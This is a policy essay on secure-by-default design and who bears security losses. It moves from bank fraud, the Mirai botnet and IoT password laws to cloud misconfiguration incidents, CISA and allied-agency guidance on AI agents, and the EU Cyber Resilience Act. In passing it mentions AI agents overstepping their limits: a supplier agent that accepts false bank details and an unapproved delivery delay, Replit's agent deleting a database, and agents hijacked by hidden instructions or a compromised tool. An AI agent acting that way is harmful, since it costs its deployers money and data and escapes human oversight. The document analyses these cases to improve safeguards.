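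When business customers sued over stolen money, American courts asked whether the bank's security had been commercially reasonable, and banks that fell short bore the loss. But in the Choice Escrow case, the bank won after showing that the customer had turned down an option to require a second person's approval for payments. British rules went further in 2024, requiring banks to reimburse many customers whom fraudsters had tricked into making a payment.

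The more useful protections work outside the customer's computer. In Germany's chipTAN system, a separate device shows the recipient and the amount before the customer confirms a payment, so malware on her computer cannot change either without the change showing on the device. The bank still does not know whom she means to pay, but it has a reliable way to ask her.

An agent platform could do the same for the factory. When the supplier agent tries to change payment details, the platform could hold the change and send the old and new account numbers to the clerk's phone, through a channel the agent cannot use. Such requests would be rare enough for her to read. The factory would have to name someone to answer them, and that person would have to call the real supplier on a known number. The vendor's lack of knowledge about the factory's business is a good reason to ask the factory before letting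 the change go through.

The comparison has limits. A bank can stop a payment because the money passes through its systems, and it can spread fraud losses across millions of paying customers. Microsoft could do something similar for actions that pass through Copilot Studio, though many of the resulting losses would be harder to value than a stolen sum. The volunteers who maintain a free MCP toolkit collect no fees that could pay for claims, and they never see what other people's agents do with it, but they can still put a warning in the code.

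## Factory passwords and the move from advice to law

Banks began protecting their customers' devices because regulators and courts made banks bear more of the losses. The makers of cheap internet-connected cameras and routers faced no such pressure in 2016. Many gave every unit of a model the same factory password and left buyers to change it. Malware called Mirai used those passwords to take over hundreds of thousands of devices. Governments responded first with advice and later with laws that made manufacturers responsible for the passwords.

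### How Mirai spread

Suppose a bakery owner buys a camera to watch her shop from home. She follows the setup leaflet and sees a picture on her phone. The camera also accepts remote logins, protected only by a password that the maker has put on every camera of that model. The Mirai malware searched the internet for such devices and tried a short list of common factory passwords on each. If one worked, Mirai installed itself, and the infected device then searched for others.

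The people controlling Mirai could then make the infected devices send traffic to one target at once and overwhelm it. In September 2016, one such attack hit the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with more than 600 gigabits of data per second. It was among the largest attacks on record at the time. Others hit OVH, a hosting company, and Dyn, which ran part of the internet's address system.

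*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) followed the malware for seven months and found that it peaked at 600,000 infections. According to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*, Mirai had infected 200,000 to 300,000 devices by the end of September, peaked at the end of November and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. The researchers linked Mirai's passwords to 84 devices or vendors. Fewer than a hundred manufacturers could therefore probably have prevented most of the infections before sale, whereas afterwards hundreds of thousands of owners each had to change a password.

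The bakery owner had little reason to change her camera's factory password. She may not have known that the camera accepted remote logins, and on some models the maker had fixed the password in software that owners could not change. The camera kept working after the infection, and the victims were websites she had never visited. The maker had little reason to act either, because shoppers could compare cameras on price and picture quality but not on password security.

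People who deploy AI agents have a stronger incentive to be careful than the bakery owner, who lost almost nothing. The factory in the earlier example lost its own money when its supplier agent accepted false bank details. But the purchasing clerk knew no more about her agent's risks than the bakery owner knew about remote logins. Some of the harm from agents also falls on outsiders, such as the gym customer who lost her place on a waiting list.

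### The laws in California and Britain

California passed Senate Bill 327 in 2018, and it took effect on 1 January 2020. The law requires the maker of a connected device to give it "a reasonable security feature or features" suited to what the device does and the information it handles (LegiScan, *CA SB327*). For devices that people can log in to from outside the local network, a security feature counts as reasonable if each device has its own preprogrammed password or the user has to create a new way of logging in before using the device for the first time (Justia, *2018 California Code*, 2018).

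This part of the law works much like a safe harbour, which protects a vendor from liability if it follows a stated standard. A camera maker can print a different password on each box instead of guessing what a court would consider reasonable for logins, but it still has to guess for the rest of the device's security. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *California Passes New Connected Device Cybersecurity Law* notes that buyers cannot sue under the law, which leaves enforcement to the state's Attorney General and names no specific penalties.

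In 2018, the British government published a voluntary code of practice for consumer devices and expected the industry to regulate itself. Taylor Wessing's *The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Bill* explains that doubts about how many companies were following the code, and continuing security problems, led to an Act of Parliament in December 2022. By then, the European standards body ETSI had published EN 303 645, a standard for consumer devices that begins with a ban on universal default passwords. Such a standard binds a manufacturer only if a law or contract refers to it. The European Union has since written its own binding rules on defaults.

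*The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023), a set of British regulations in force since 29 April 2024, contains the exact rule. A password must be either unique to each product or chosen by the user. If it is unique to the product, it must not be:

- one of a series that differs only by a counter, such as "password1" and "password2"
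- based on publicly available information
- based on a serial number or similar identifier, unless the maker has used an accepted method of encryption or keyed hashing
- guessable in any other way that good industry practice would not accept

The regulations also require the maker to publish a contact for reporting security problems and the minimum period for which it will supply security updates. They do not set a length for that period.

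*The teeth of the UK's IoT security legislation*, a commentary on the draft, points out that the password rule does not apply while a device is in its factory state. A maker can use one shared password for set-up if the buyer then has to choose another. The regulations set no minimum strength for the buyer's choice, so a maker can comply even if the bakery owner types "bakery1". They also exclude the keys that programs use to identify themselves to one another. AI agents often rely on such keys, so a law for agents could not just copy the wording.

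The *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022* sets a maximum penalty of £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, so the percentage applies to companies with revenue above £250 million. If the breach continues after the deadline for paying, the government can add up to £20,000 a day. The money goes to the state, not to the owners of infected cameras or the websites those cameras attacked. The law firm Stephenson Harwood says the regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards, can also ask a court to order the forfeiture of products that break the rules.

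The Mirai figures stop in early 2017, before either law existed, so they cannot show what effect the laws had. They do show why that effect is hard to measure. Infections fell by five-sixths in three months without either law, so a similar fall after 2020 or 2024 would not prove that a law had caused it. Cameras sold before a law takes effect also stay in use for years. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam, where neither law applies, accounted for 41.5% of Mirai infections, although a maker that changes a model for British buyers may well change it for everyone. A better test would compare similar new models from makers that do and do not sell into markets with such a law. Compliance is much easier to check, since an inspector can buy two cameras and compare their passwords.

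### CISA's voluntary pledge

For business software, the United States relied on persuasion. In April 2023, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched its Secure by Design programme with a white paper that set out three principles: software makers should take ownership of their customers' security outcomes, be open about their products' weaknesses, and make security a responsibility of senior management. The first principle goes further than most vendors' version of shared responsibility, because it covers what happens after the customer installs the product.

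A year later, CISA asked companies to sign its *Secure by Design Pledge*, which committed them to a good-faith effort over one year towards seven goals. CISA announced 68 signatories in 2024 and later reported more than 250. By mid-2026 there were 367, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal*. The right-hand column below is not part of the pledge.

| Goal | What the company works towards | What an outsider could check |
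| --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-factor authentication | More customers using a second login step | Whether it comes switched on |
| Default passwords | Fewer passwords shared across a product | Whether two new installations have the same one |
| Classes of vulnerability | Fewer flaws of at least one common type | Only the flaws that someone has published |
| Security patches | More customers installing updates | Whether updates install automatically |
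| Disclosure policy | Permission for researchers to test products and report flaws | Whether the policy exists and what it allows |
| Vulnerability records | Prompt, complete public entries for serious flaws | The entries, but not the flaws left out |
| Evidence of intrusions | Logs that help customers investigate | Which logs come with the basic product, but not whether anyone reads them |

The pledge leaves out physical devices such as the cameras Mirai infected, though companies may report progress on them. It covers cloud services for businesses, including agent builders like Copilot Studio. Companies decide which products to start with and how to show progress, and CISA does not enforce the pledge or verify that they keep it. The figures in the pledge are only suggestions. CISA gives six months as an example of how long a cloud provider might keep logs at no extra charge, so Microsoft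 does not break the pledge by keeping Entra sign-in records for 30 days by default.

In June 2025, CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* listed ten companies, including Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare, Fortinet, Microsoft and Snowflake. Some reported specific changes, though these are the companies' own accounts. Snowflake, which stores companies' data, set November 2025 as its date for blocking password-only logins. Cloudflare described automatic audit logs and work to reduce a class of vulnerability. The list probably understates progress, because signatories could publish their reports elsewhere. Google, for example, was not among the ten, but CISA has praised it for work in line with the pledge.

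CISA did not plan to penalise companies that fell behind. Six months after the pledge launched, CISA official Jack Cable told the news site The Record that it had helped companies make small improvements faster than before. He also said CISA would not remove signatories that failed to deliver. ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA's cyber resilience program* had already pointed out that the agency could do little if companies worked only on the goals they liked.

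In August 2026, CISA published a review of software vulnerabilities in the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, with discouraging results. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) reports that 41.5% of the entries in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws belong to types that have been among the most common almost every year since 2019. The article concludes that voluntary pledges "have underdelivered". That may be right, but the figure can't prove it, because the catalogue includes products from companies that never signed the pledge, and nobody knows how many such flaws there would have been without it.

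The programme still existed in late 2026, but in a weaker position. In July, a CISA official presented new advice on reporting vulnerabilities as support for Secure by Design (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*). The four-year strategy CISA released in October includes an objective on software-security guidance (GitLab, *What CISA's new cyber strategy means for how you ship software*), but *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) described the agency as still recovering from major staff cuts. In November, the programme's former leaders, Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, launched their own organisation to develop the work further (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*).

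### What security agencies ask of agent vendors

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents, written with the US National Security Agency and the cyber-security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), gives non-binding advice to developers, vendors and operators (roughly the deployers in the earlier examples).

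| What the agencies recommend | Whom they mainly address |
| --- | --- |
| Points at which a person can watch, interrupt or approve the agent's work | Developers |
| "Fail-safe defaults and containment mechanisms" to limit damage | Developers and vendors |
| Comprehensive logging "by default" | Developers and vendors |
| A default that makes agents "stop and escalate issues to human reviewers" when uncertain | Vendors and operators |
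| Human approval before high-impact actions | Vendors and operators |
| Clear responsibility for errors | Vendors and operators |
| Continuous monitoring and auditing | Operators |

Developers and vendors should therefore deliver a product that fails safely and keeps records, while operators should keep watching it. The operators' share is much larger than it looks in the table. The agencies want them to "monitor all agent operations, including internal processes, not just the inputs and outputs", and also recommend several independent monitoring systems, alerts for unusual behaviour and regular attempts to break in. The agencies wrote for governments, critical infrastructure and industry. A large bank might manage all this, but the purchasing clerk's employer could do so only if the vendor built most of it into the platform.

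The agencies address several of the recommendations to vendors and operators together, without saying who should act if the other does not. For example, they say that system designers or operators, never the agent itself, should decide when an agent needs human approval. But if the vendor leaves that decision to the operator and the operator never opens the settings page, the agent runs without approval and each can blame the other.

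In the clerk's case, the fail-safe default probably would not have caught the email about the late bearings. It stops the agent when the model is uncertain, and the email looked like a routine question to anyone who did not know the production schedule. A rule that held every new commitment to a supplier for approval would have caught it.

One of the agencies' own scenarios shows how little a log may help. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The log records every step under the trusted agent's identity, so the entries look legitimate and the attack takes longer to discover.

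The agencies warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that logs may be so long and repetitive that the important entries are hard to find. They consider current evaluation methods so incomplete that reliably validating an agent's security is "nearly impossible". For now, they advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate gave individuals the same advice and told them to keep a person reviewing what their agents do. This advice is hard to reconcile with products that let an office worker connect a company mailbox in an afternoon. A vendor that expected customers to follow it could ship new agents with read-only access and make each further permission a deliberate choice.

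### What an inspector could check

The password rule suits legislation because it concerns one property of the device. The requirement is the same for a camera in a bakery or a warehouse, and the maker can meet it without knowing anything about the buyer. It also causes the buyer almost no inconvenience.

Adequate monitoring is different because it depends on what the agent does. If the bakery owner uses an agent to answer questions about opening hours, checking a few replies each week is enough. The factory's supplier agent can change bank details, so someone has to review each change before it takes effect. Both agents might run on the same platform with the same log and settings. An inspector who examined only the platform could not tell that weekly review was enough for the bakery's agent but not the factory's. She would have to know what each agent is for, who reviews it, how quickly,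 and whether that person can stop it.

Legislators could avoid this problem by requiring something easy to count, such as human approval of every action. But Claude Code users approve nearly every prompt, which suggests that such a rule would achieve little. A vendor could prove full compliance even if its customers clicked "yes" without reading.

That still leaves a good deal that a rule could cover. An inspector could create a new agent, change none of its settings and check whether:

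- the platform logs the agent's actions from the first run
- the agent is unable to change or delete its own log
- the agent has an identity separate from its maker's
- an administrator can stop this agent without stopping all the others
- a change to payment details waits for a person's approval

The first four make sense for almost any business platform. The last involves a judgement about which actions are dangerous, but a short list could apply to most customers, who could then turn off approval for the actions they wanted to automate.

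OpenClaw requires a login for outside connections, which shows that rules like these can work in software. The sample token in E2B's quick-start guide was in effect a shared factory password, but the British law would not have covered it, because the law applies to connected devices and the token belonged to software on a rented machine.

Checks on agents would have to continue after launch, because a vendor can replace an agent platform's language model or change its logging overnight, whereas a camera's printed password stays the same for years. Some of the gaps that Datadog found in Copilot Studio's audit log apparently returned after Microsoft fixed them, so an inspector who checked the product in between would have passed it.

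California's combination of a general duty and a safe harbour could be adapted for agents, but much would depend on which measures qualified for the safe harbour. If a law treated logging as reasonable monitoring, a vendor could switch on a log, supply no alerts and claim protection when an agent paid three invoices to a stranger. A safer version would give the vendor credit for each measure only against the harm it can prevent. Giving the agent a separate identity would count in a case where an administrator could not cut off its access, and requiring approval for payments would count in a case where the agent paid the wrong person. Anything beyond that would still need a judgement about the particular agent and its work.

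## Cloud services with public data, optional two-step login and paid logs

California and Britain passed laws to change one default in connected devices. Microsoft, Amazon and Snowflake changed defaults in their cloud services without such a law, after outsiders could access customers' data. In three of the four episodes below, customers could have prevented the harm by choosing different settings. In the fourth, they could not have prevented the harm but could have paid for the log that revealed it.

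### Power Apps portals

Office staff build apps in Power Apps much as they build agents in Copilot Studio. A portal is a public website attached to such an app. For example, a county health department might build a portal where residents book vaccinations. It would hold both the clinics' addresses, which should be public, and the residents' birth dates, which should be private.

In early 2021, a portal stored its data in tables and displayed it through lists. The tables had permissions that kept strangers out, but these did not apply to a list unless the portal's builder turned on a separate setting, which was off by default. If the builder left it off and switched on a feed to share data such as bookings with another program, anyone on the internet could read that data. Zenity attributes the leak to both the insecure default and the user's choice to turn on the feed.

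The security company UpGuard came across an open portal in May 2021 and looked for others. UpGuard's *By Design* (2021) reports more than a thousand open lists on a few hundred portals. The company notified 47 organisations, including American Airlines, Ford and the state of Indiana. Some lists held COVID-19 vaccination appointments. One at the trucking company J.B. Hunt held 253,288 numbers formatted like US Social Security numbers.

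UpGuard counted 38 million exposed records, but one person can have several. Indiana's two largest lists contained about 1.09 million records on 749,618 people. Exposed records also weren't necessarily stolen. Indiana eventually got access logs from Microsoft, which showed that nobody except UpGuard had downloaded the state's data.

UpGuard reported the problem to Microsoft on 24 June. Five days later Microsoft closed the case because it considered the behaviour "to be by design". Microsoft's documentation did warn that the feed would be public without the extra setting. Indiana accused UpGuard of having "improperly accessed" the data. UpGuard agreed with Microsoft that this was not strictly a software vulnerability, but argued that a vendor should change a product that so many customers misconfigure in the same way.

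UpGuard had the better argument, because a warning that Microsoft's own employees overlooked was unlikely to protect a county health department. Several government bodies told UpGuard that they had reviewed their apps' security and missed the problem. Microsoft's staff had made the same mistake, and one of their portals exposed 332,000 records of people on the company's global payroll.

SiliconANGLE's *Misconfigured Microsoft Power Apps applications found to expose 38M records* (2021) reports that Microsoft changed the default in early August. New portals then had list permissions switched on, and Microsoft released a tool that let owners of existing portals check for open lists. Owners who wanted public data could still turn the permissions off.

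UpGuard said that month that the vast majority of the affected apps it had found were no longer public, including all those with sensitive information. The new default probably contributed little to this, because it applied to new portals and UpGuard had spent weeks contacting the owners of old ones. Most of the owners UpGuard describes ended public access within days of being told. New York City's transport authority took two weeks, mainly because UpGuard struggled to find anyone there who would act.

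The new default did not prevent similar choices elsewhere in the Power Platform. Three years later, Bargury reported Copilot Studio bots that were open because of their default settings.

### Amazon S3 storage

S3, the file-storage service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), stores customers' files in containers called buckets. InfoQ (2022) points out that buckets have always been private by default, so a customer had to make a bucket public before strangers could read its files.

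Customers can easily make private data public by accident. Suppose the factory's programmer wants to send a supplier one technical drawing. She makes the bucket public because that is the quickest way to get a working link, and forgets that it also holds the factory's contracts. Security researchers and journalists have reported many such exposures, though there seems to be no reliable total. Under shared responsibility, the customer was to blame, because S3 had worked as the customer configured it.

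In 2018, AWS added Block Public Access, a setting that overrides later attempts to open a bucket to the public. With the block on, the programmer's attempt would have failed, and she would have had to remove the block deliberately or find another way to send the drawing. In 2021, AWS also let customers disable access control lists, an older, hard-to-track method of granting permissions.

According to AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022), buckets that customers created by hand in the management console had these protections by default, but buckets they created with a command, a script or a template did not. An inspector who tested only the console in 2018 would have passed AWS, although its larger customers often create buckets by script. OpenClaw's default listening address also depended on how the user installed it.

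In April 2023, AWS applied both protections to every new bucket, however the customer created it, and the change reached all regions by the end of the month (AWS, 2023). AWS had already been recommending both settings. It probably waited partly because a new default can break customers' scripts. Help Net Security's *Amazon S3 to apply security best practices for all new buckets* warned that some scripts would need updating.

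AWS left existing buckets as they were, and customers can remove the block from new ones, as some public websites require. Help Net Security notes that most uses of S3 don't require public access, so the default suits most customers and adds a step for the others. It should prevent accidents like the programmer's, but the number it has prevented is unknown because there appears to be no public count of exposed buckets before and after the change.

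### Passwords at Snowflake

Until late 2024, Snowflake by default let people sign in to a company's stored data with only a password. Customers could require a second step, such as a code from a phone, but many did not.

In spring 2024, criminals signed in to Snowflake customers' accounts with stolen passwords, copied the data and demanded money. They compromised more than 160 customers, including the bank Santander and the ticket seller Ticketmaster, according to Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree*. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigated and found that malware on employees' and contractors' computers had collected most of the passwords, some as early as 2020. Login details for about 80% of the accounts had been exposed before the attacks, SecurityWeek reports.

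Mandiant found that the affected accounts shared three weaknesses, according to Cybersecurity Dive: they did not require a second login step, their stolen passwords still worked, and they did not restrict sign-ins to trusted locations. Fixing any one of these would probably have stopped a thief who had only an old password.

Computer Weekly described the victims as organisations that had "failed to pay proper attention" to their credentials. Mandiant, as quoted by SiliconANGLE (2024), referred to "missed opportunities to further secure credentials" without saying who had missed them. The case against the customers is stronger here than in the Power Apps episode, because the attackers had not exploited a flaw in Snowflake's software and a bank has security staff who understand the purpose of two-step login. But only Snowflake could have required two-step login of all 160 customers at once,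 and it was best placed to see how many accounts still relied on passwords alone.

Snowflake soon accepted that it should require stronger login security. Starting in October 2024, it made two-step login the default for new accounts. Extending the requirement to existing accounts took much longer than planned.

| Announced | Snowflake's plan |
| --- | --- |
| 2024 | Block all password-only sign-ins by November 2025 |
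| May 2025 | Require a second step at Snowflake's own web interface first, and exempt other tools until March 2026 |
| October 2025 | Complete the last stage between August and October 2026 |
| March 2026 | Keep those dates, but let customers manage an extension if they need more time |

Snowflake's *Mandatory multi-factor authentication on Snowsight login (Temporarily disabled)* shows that the company also temporarily withdrew part of the change in 2025. Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* says the company made the October revision because customers complained that the earlier timetable was too complex.

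The delays had practical causes. Snowflake's *The New Strong Authentication Hub* (2026) explains that large customers have many analysts who sign in through other companies' reporting tools, and many programs that sign in with stored passwords. If Snowflake had blocked all these sign-ins on one day, some firms' overnight reports would not have run. The hub lists the users and programs that a customer has to deal with before the deadline.

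Programs that run unattended need a different solution because they can't read a code from someone's phone. Snowflake plans to stop them from using passwords and move them to other kinds of credentials, including one that requires no stored secret. An AI agent that queries a database overnight can't read the code either. Two-step login protects a clerk's account from a thief who tries to sign in as her, but it doesn't restrict an agent that already has a working connection.

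Two years after the thefts, some long-standing users could still reach their company's data through a reporting tool with only a password. Trial accounts and reader accounts remain exempt. Customers use reader accounts to share data with outsiders. Snowflake's timetable and its March announcement contain no figures on break-ins, so they can't show how much the requirement has helped customers who already have it.

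### Storm-0558 and logs that cost extra

In 2023, Microsoft's hosted email service, Exchange Online, could log each time a person or program opened a customer's messages. Microsoft supplied this log, called MailItemsAccessed, only to customers with a premium licence, and gave other customers a more basic one.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how the group Storm-0558, which the board links to China, broke into the email service. The board was a US government panel that investigated serious security incidents. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it work for business and government mailboxes too.

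The group read mail at 22 organisations and in 503 personal accounts. Its targets included Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. No password or second login step would have kept the group out, because a forged token bypasses both.

The State Department detected the intrusion, which Microsoft had missed, because the department had bought the premium licence and written its own alert. The alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", searched the log for unusual access to mailboxes. When it went off on 16 June, the activity could have been innocent, and the rule had produced false alarms before. The department's analysts investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft the same day.

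The Commerce Department had no such licence and learned of the intrusion from Microsoft a week later. Microsoft then switched on the premium log, which could record only activity from that point on. Microsoft's first reports dated the theft of Commerce's data to 21 June, and logs it provided later showed that the intruders had first got in on 6 June. British investigators could not verify what Microsoft told them about earlier activity, because the British victims had no premium logs either.

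The board blamed Microsoft for the intrusion and called it preventable. Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer signing keys in 2021, after a replacement caused an outage, and it had no alert for keys that were too old. Other large cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. The board did not fault the victims for choosing a cheaper licence, and it wrote that the practice of selling detailed security logs as an extra "should stop."

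The board recommended that cloud companies log all access to a customer's business data, make those logs available at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months. These measures would have given the other victims a chance to discover the intrusion themselves and evidence of what Storm-0558 had read, but would not have stopped it from forging tokens.

Microsoft had by then agreed to much of this. In July 2023, it promised in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* to give ordinary customers the email-access log and more than 30 other types of record at no extra cost. It also raised the standard retention period from 90 to 180 days. The intrusion may have hastened the decision but was not its only cause. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said in the same announcement that her agency had been working with Microsoft on the logs for over a year.

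CISA announced in February 2024 that all civilian federal agencies would get the logs that month, whatever their licence. In a notice to administrators, Microsoft scheduled the standard release for other customers between late June and mid-September 2024, more than a year after the intrusion.

The free logs also had gaps. Records of what people search for in email and documents were off by default, although in *CISA, OMB, ONCD and Microsoft collaborate on new logging playbook*, Casey Kahsen of Microsoft, posting as ckahsen (2024), called them "critical" for tracing an intruder. Microsoft warned in its notice that mailboxes whose audit settings an administrator had changed might not produce the new email records either, so a customer with such mailboxes might have learned of the gap only when it needed the records.

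Premium customers still get longer log retention and better analysis tools. Directions on Microsoft (2023) reported that some customers and observers considered logs too essential to security to be a premium feature, and that Microsoft had not made all of them free. Microsoft now makes a similar distinction between basic and paid features for agents with its Agent 365 licence.

### How well anyone has measured the effect of defaults

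The four episodes provide little measurement of how much a safer default protects customers. The Power Apps case comes closest to showing that a bad default causes harm. Dozens of unconnected organisations, with different staff and expertise, all made the same mistake, and carelessness alone is a poor explanation for that. But UpGuard does not report how many portals used the feed safely, so nobody can calculate how often the old default led to a leak.

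The State Department's success is limited evidence for giving everyone better logs, because it is one case and the department had specialist analysts and three years of experience with suspicious access to mailboxes. A small firm with the same log might have noticed nothing.

Two-step login offers a better test because companies can count hijacked accounts. Google began enrolling users automatically in 2021. Microsoft has required extra login checks of new business customers since 2019, through a package of settings called security defaults, which administrators can turn off. Both companies have reported fewer compromised accounts among the users these changes covered. This evidence is more direct than anything from the four episodes, but the companies were reporting on their own products and did not assign the settings at random.

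Because the defaults weren't randomly assigned, customers who get or keep one can differ from those who don't. Google started with accounts that already had a backup way to log in, so those users may have been easier to protect than the rest. A business that keeps Microsoft's security defaults may have a less complicated set-up than one that turns them off. If so, some of the difference between the two groups would have existed under any default.

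Vendors could produce better evidence with little extra work, because they often introduce changes gradually. Snowflake planned to apply its last stage to different accounts at different times over three months. If it chose the order at random, it could compare break-ins at accounts that already had the requirement with those at accounts still waiting for it. Customers who ask for an extension would complicate the comparison, since they may have the oldest and least secure systems, but Snowflake could still count them in the group it first assigned them to. Microsoft could test Copilot Studio's defaults the same way, by counting how many agents end up open to the public with and without a new restriction, and outside researchers could check the totals.

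Such a test would have to measure harm as well as settings. If a new default blocks a team's work, its administrator may move the data to a less secure service, and a vendor that measured only settings would still record an improvement.

### What the new defaults did not reach

Vendors found it much easier to change defaults for new customers than for existing ones.

| Change | New customers or items | Existing ones |
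| --- | --- | --- |
| List permissions in Power Apps | On from August 2021 | A tool to look for open lists |
| Block on public access in S3 | On for console users from 2018, for all new buckets from April 2023 | No change |
| Two-step login at Snowflake | Default from October 2024 | Required in stages, with the last due by October 2026 |
| Email-access log in Exchange Online | On by default | Switched on automatically during 2024, unless the customer had changed its audit settings |

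Microsoft could switch on the log for existing customers because an extra record rarely stops anything from working. The other three changes restrict access, which can break a website or report that somebody relies on. Similarly, a platform vendor has little excuse for leaving old agents without logs, but it has reason to be careful before removing their permissions. For example, giving Copilot Studio's older agents an identity used only to label their actions in a log should break very little.

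Where a restriction could break something, Snowflake's approach is better than AWS's. Snowflake told customers which users and programs the change would affect, gave them dates, and then made the safer setting compulsory. AWS's approach leaves a bucket from 2016 unprotected until its owner turns on the block, and the owner may have left the company. But Snowflake's deadlines slipped, and each delay gave thieves longer to use old passwords, although it helped customers with complicated systems.

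Some customers have good reasons to depart from a default. A health department wants its list of clinics to be public, and a shop wants its product photographs to load for everyone. But exceptions tend to stay in place after they are no longer needed. If the factory's programmer removes the block from a bucket to share one drawing, the bucket stays open after the supplier has downloaded it, and any contract a colleague adds later also becomes public. A vendor could make exceptions expire, so that the bucket closes after 30 days unless the programmer confirms that it should stay open. Microsoft recommends expiring access for agents for much the same reason. A shop could still choose a permanent exception for its photographs.

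Customers still had to read the logs once they were free. The board heard that few organisations analysed MailItemsAccessed in detail even when they had it, and that smaller ones would struggle to. According to Kahsen, the expanded logs could increase the data flowing into a customer's security system up to tenfold, and agencies should plan for the expense. Microsoft did not charge for the records, but a customer could still end up paying another company to store and search them. In January 2025, CISA (2025) published a step-by-step guide to using the logs. The guide was helpful for a government department with trained analysts, but a factory's two-person IT team is unlikely to work through it.

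The Power Apps customers, by contrast, would have read their access logs, but Microsoft held them. Indiana's health department had to request its logs, and more than a month after UpGuard's first email it still did not know when the data had been downloaded. An agent's deployer needs to be able to open the log without asking the vendor, and to get a warning without reading the whole log.

The vendor is often best able to write that warning. The State Department built its alert rule, Big Yellow Taxi, from its own experience, and every other customer would have had to invent something similar. Microsoft ran the service for all of them and could have supplied such a rule with the log. An agent platform could likewise include an alert for changed bank details, as long as false alarms were rare.

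Someone also has to follow up on alerts. The Storm-0558 alert reached the State Department on the Friday before a holiday weekend, and the department classed it as a moderate event. Its analysts worked through the weekend and confirmed the break-in on Monday. At the factory, the purchasing clerk might not have opened the same alert until Tuesday.

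## Secure defaults and logging under the EU Cyber Resilience Act and AI Act

Microsoft, Amazon and Snowflake decided when to change a default and which existing customers to exempt. Vendors of many software products will soon lose that freedom in Europe. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires products to ship with a secure configuration and record their internal activity. The EU's AI Act goes further on logging and human oversight, but only for uses that lawmakers consider high-risk. The main duties of both laws probably don't cover the purchasing clerk's supplier agent.

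### Whom the Cyber Resilience Act binds

The Cyber Resilience Act regulates products, so its main duties fall on the manufacturer, meaning whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. These duties apply even if the manufacturer gives the product away as part of its business. Importers and distributors have lighter duties, and customers who only use the product have none. A vendor could therefore break this law by shipping an agent with unsafe settings, but a factory that only uses the agent could not break it by leaving the agent unmonitored.

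A "product with digital elements" is software or hardware that people can be expected to connect to a device or network, together with any remote data processing it needs to work. The bakery owner's camera and an app on her phone are both examples.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part the change affects. A manufacturer that builds on other people's code must also take care that this code does not weaken its product, even if the code is free. This is relevant to the dispute over Anthropic's MCP kits. If a company sold an installed agent builder whose settings page let strangers run commands, it could not defend itself just by blaming the kit underlying the product.

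### A secure configuration as delivered

Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act requires products to come "with a secure by default configuration" and to let the user reset them to their original state. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise for a tailor-made product, but an agent platform that thousands of firms buy in the same form would be unlikely to qualify.

The Cyber Resilience Act does not define "secure by default", so compliance is harder to check than under Britain's password rule, where an inspector can compare two cameras. The manufacturer assesses its product's risks, decides which requirements apply, and explains in its technical documents why any do not. An agent vendor would have to decide what a new agent may read, who may talk to it, and which actions it may take on its own.

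The manufacturer's assessment has to cover "reasonably foreseeable use", including use that results from predictable human behaviour. A vendor whose users accept nearly every approval prompt, as Anthropic's do, would find it hard to argue that prompts alone make a risky default secure.

If a company sold an agent that ran commands without asking, as OpenClaw does, it would have to consider instructions hidden in the messages the agent reads. An automatic updater that is off by default, like OpenClaw's, would be even harder to defend, because the Cyber Resilience Act requires automatic security updates to be on by default where applicable, with an easy way to turn them off.

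Customers can still choose a less safe setting later. Claude Code could presumably keep its mode that skips every permission prompt, as long as that mode was not the default. The vendor's instructions would have to describe foreseeable misuse that could create significant security risks.

The Act also covers only cybersecurity, so it leaves out many of the mistakes an agent can make. When the supplier agent accepted a two-week delay on the bearings, nobody had broken into a system or tampered with data. The Act more plausibly covers the false bank details, since it requires products to protect data from changes the user has not authorised. But the clerk had authorised the agent to edit the order sheet, and a vendor could argue that this authorisation covered the change. It is also unclear whether the Act covers Replit's deleted database. The data became unavailable, which is a security matter,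 but the product's own agent had deleted it.

### Logging, and what the opt-out concedes

Annex I also requires products to provide security information "by recording and monitoring relevant internal activity", including access or changes to data, services or functions. The user must be able to opt out.

Relevant activity for an agent would plausibly include each file it opens, each message it sends and each change to its permissions. An opt-out implies that recording is on by default, so the log has to work from the first run. A vendor could hardly reserve this basic record for customers with a premium licence, as Microsoft once did with its log of email access.

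The requirement sets no period for keeping the record and does not require an alert. "Monitoring" most naturally means that the software checks for suspicious events, since the requirement does not mention a person reviewing them. A vendor could therefore comply fully without preventing the factory's bank-account fraud.

The opt-out helps protect users' privacy, and the same annex also requires manufacturers to process no more data than the product needs. But once someone turns logging off, the law no longer guarantees a log.

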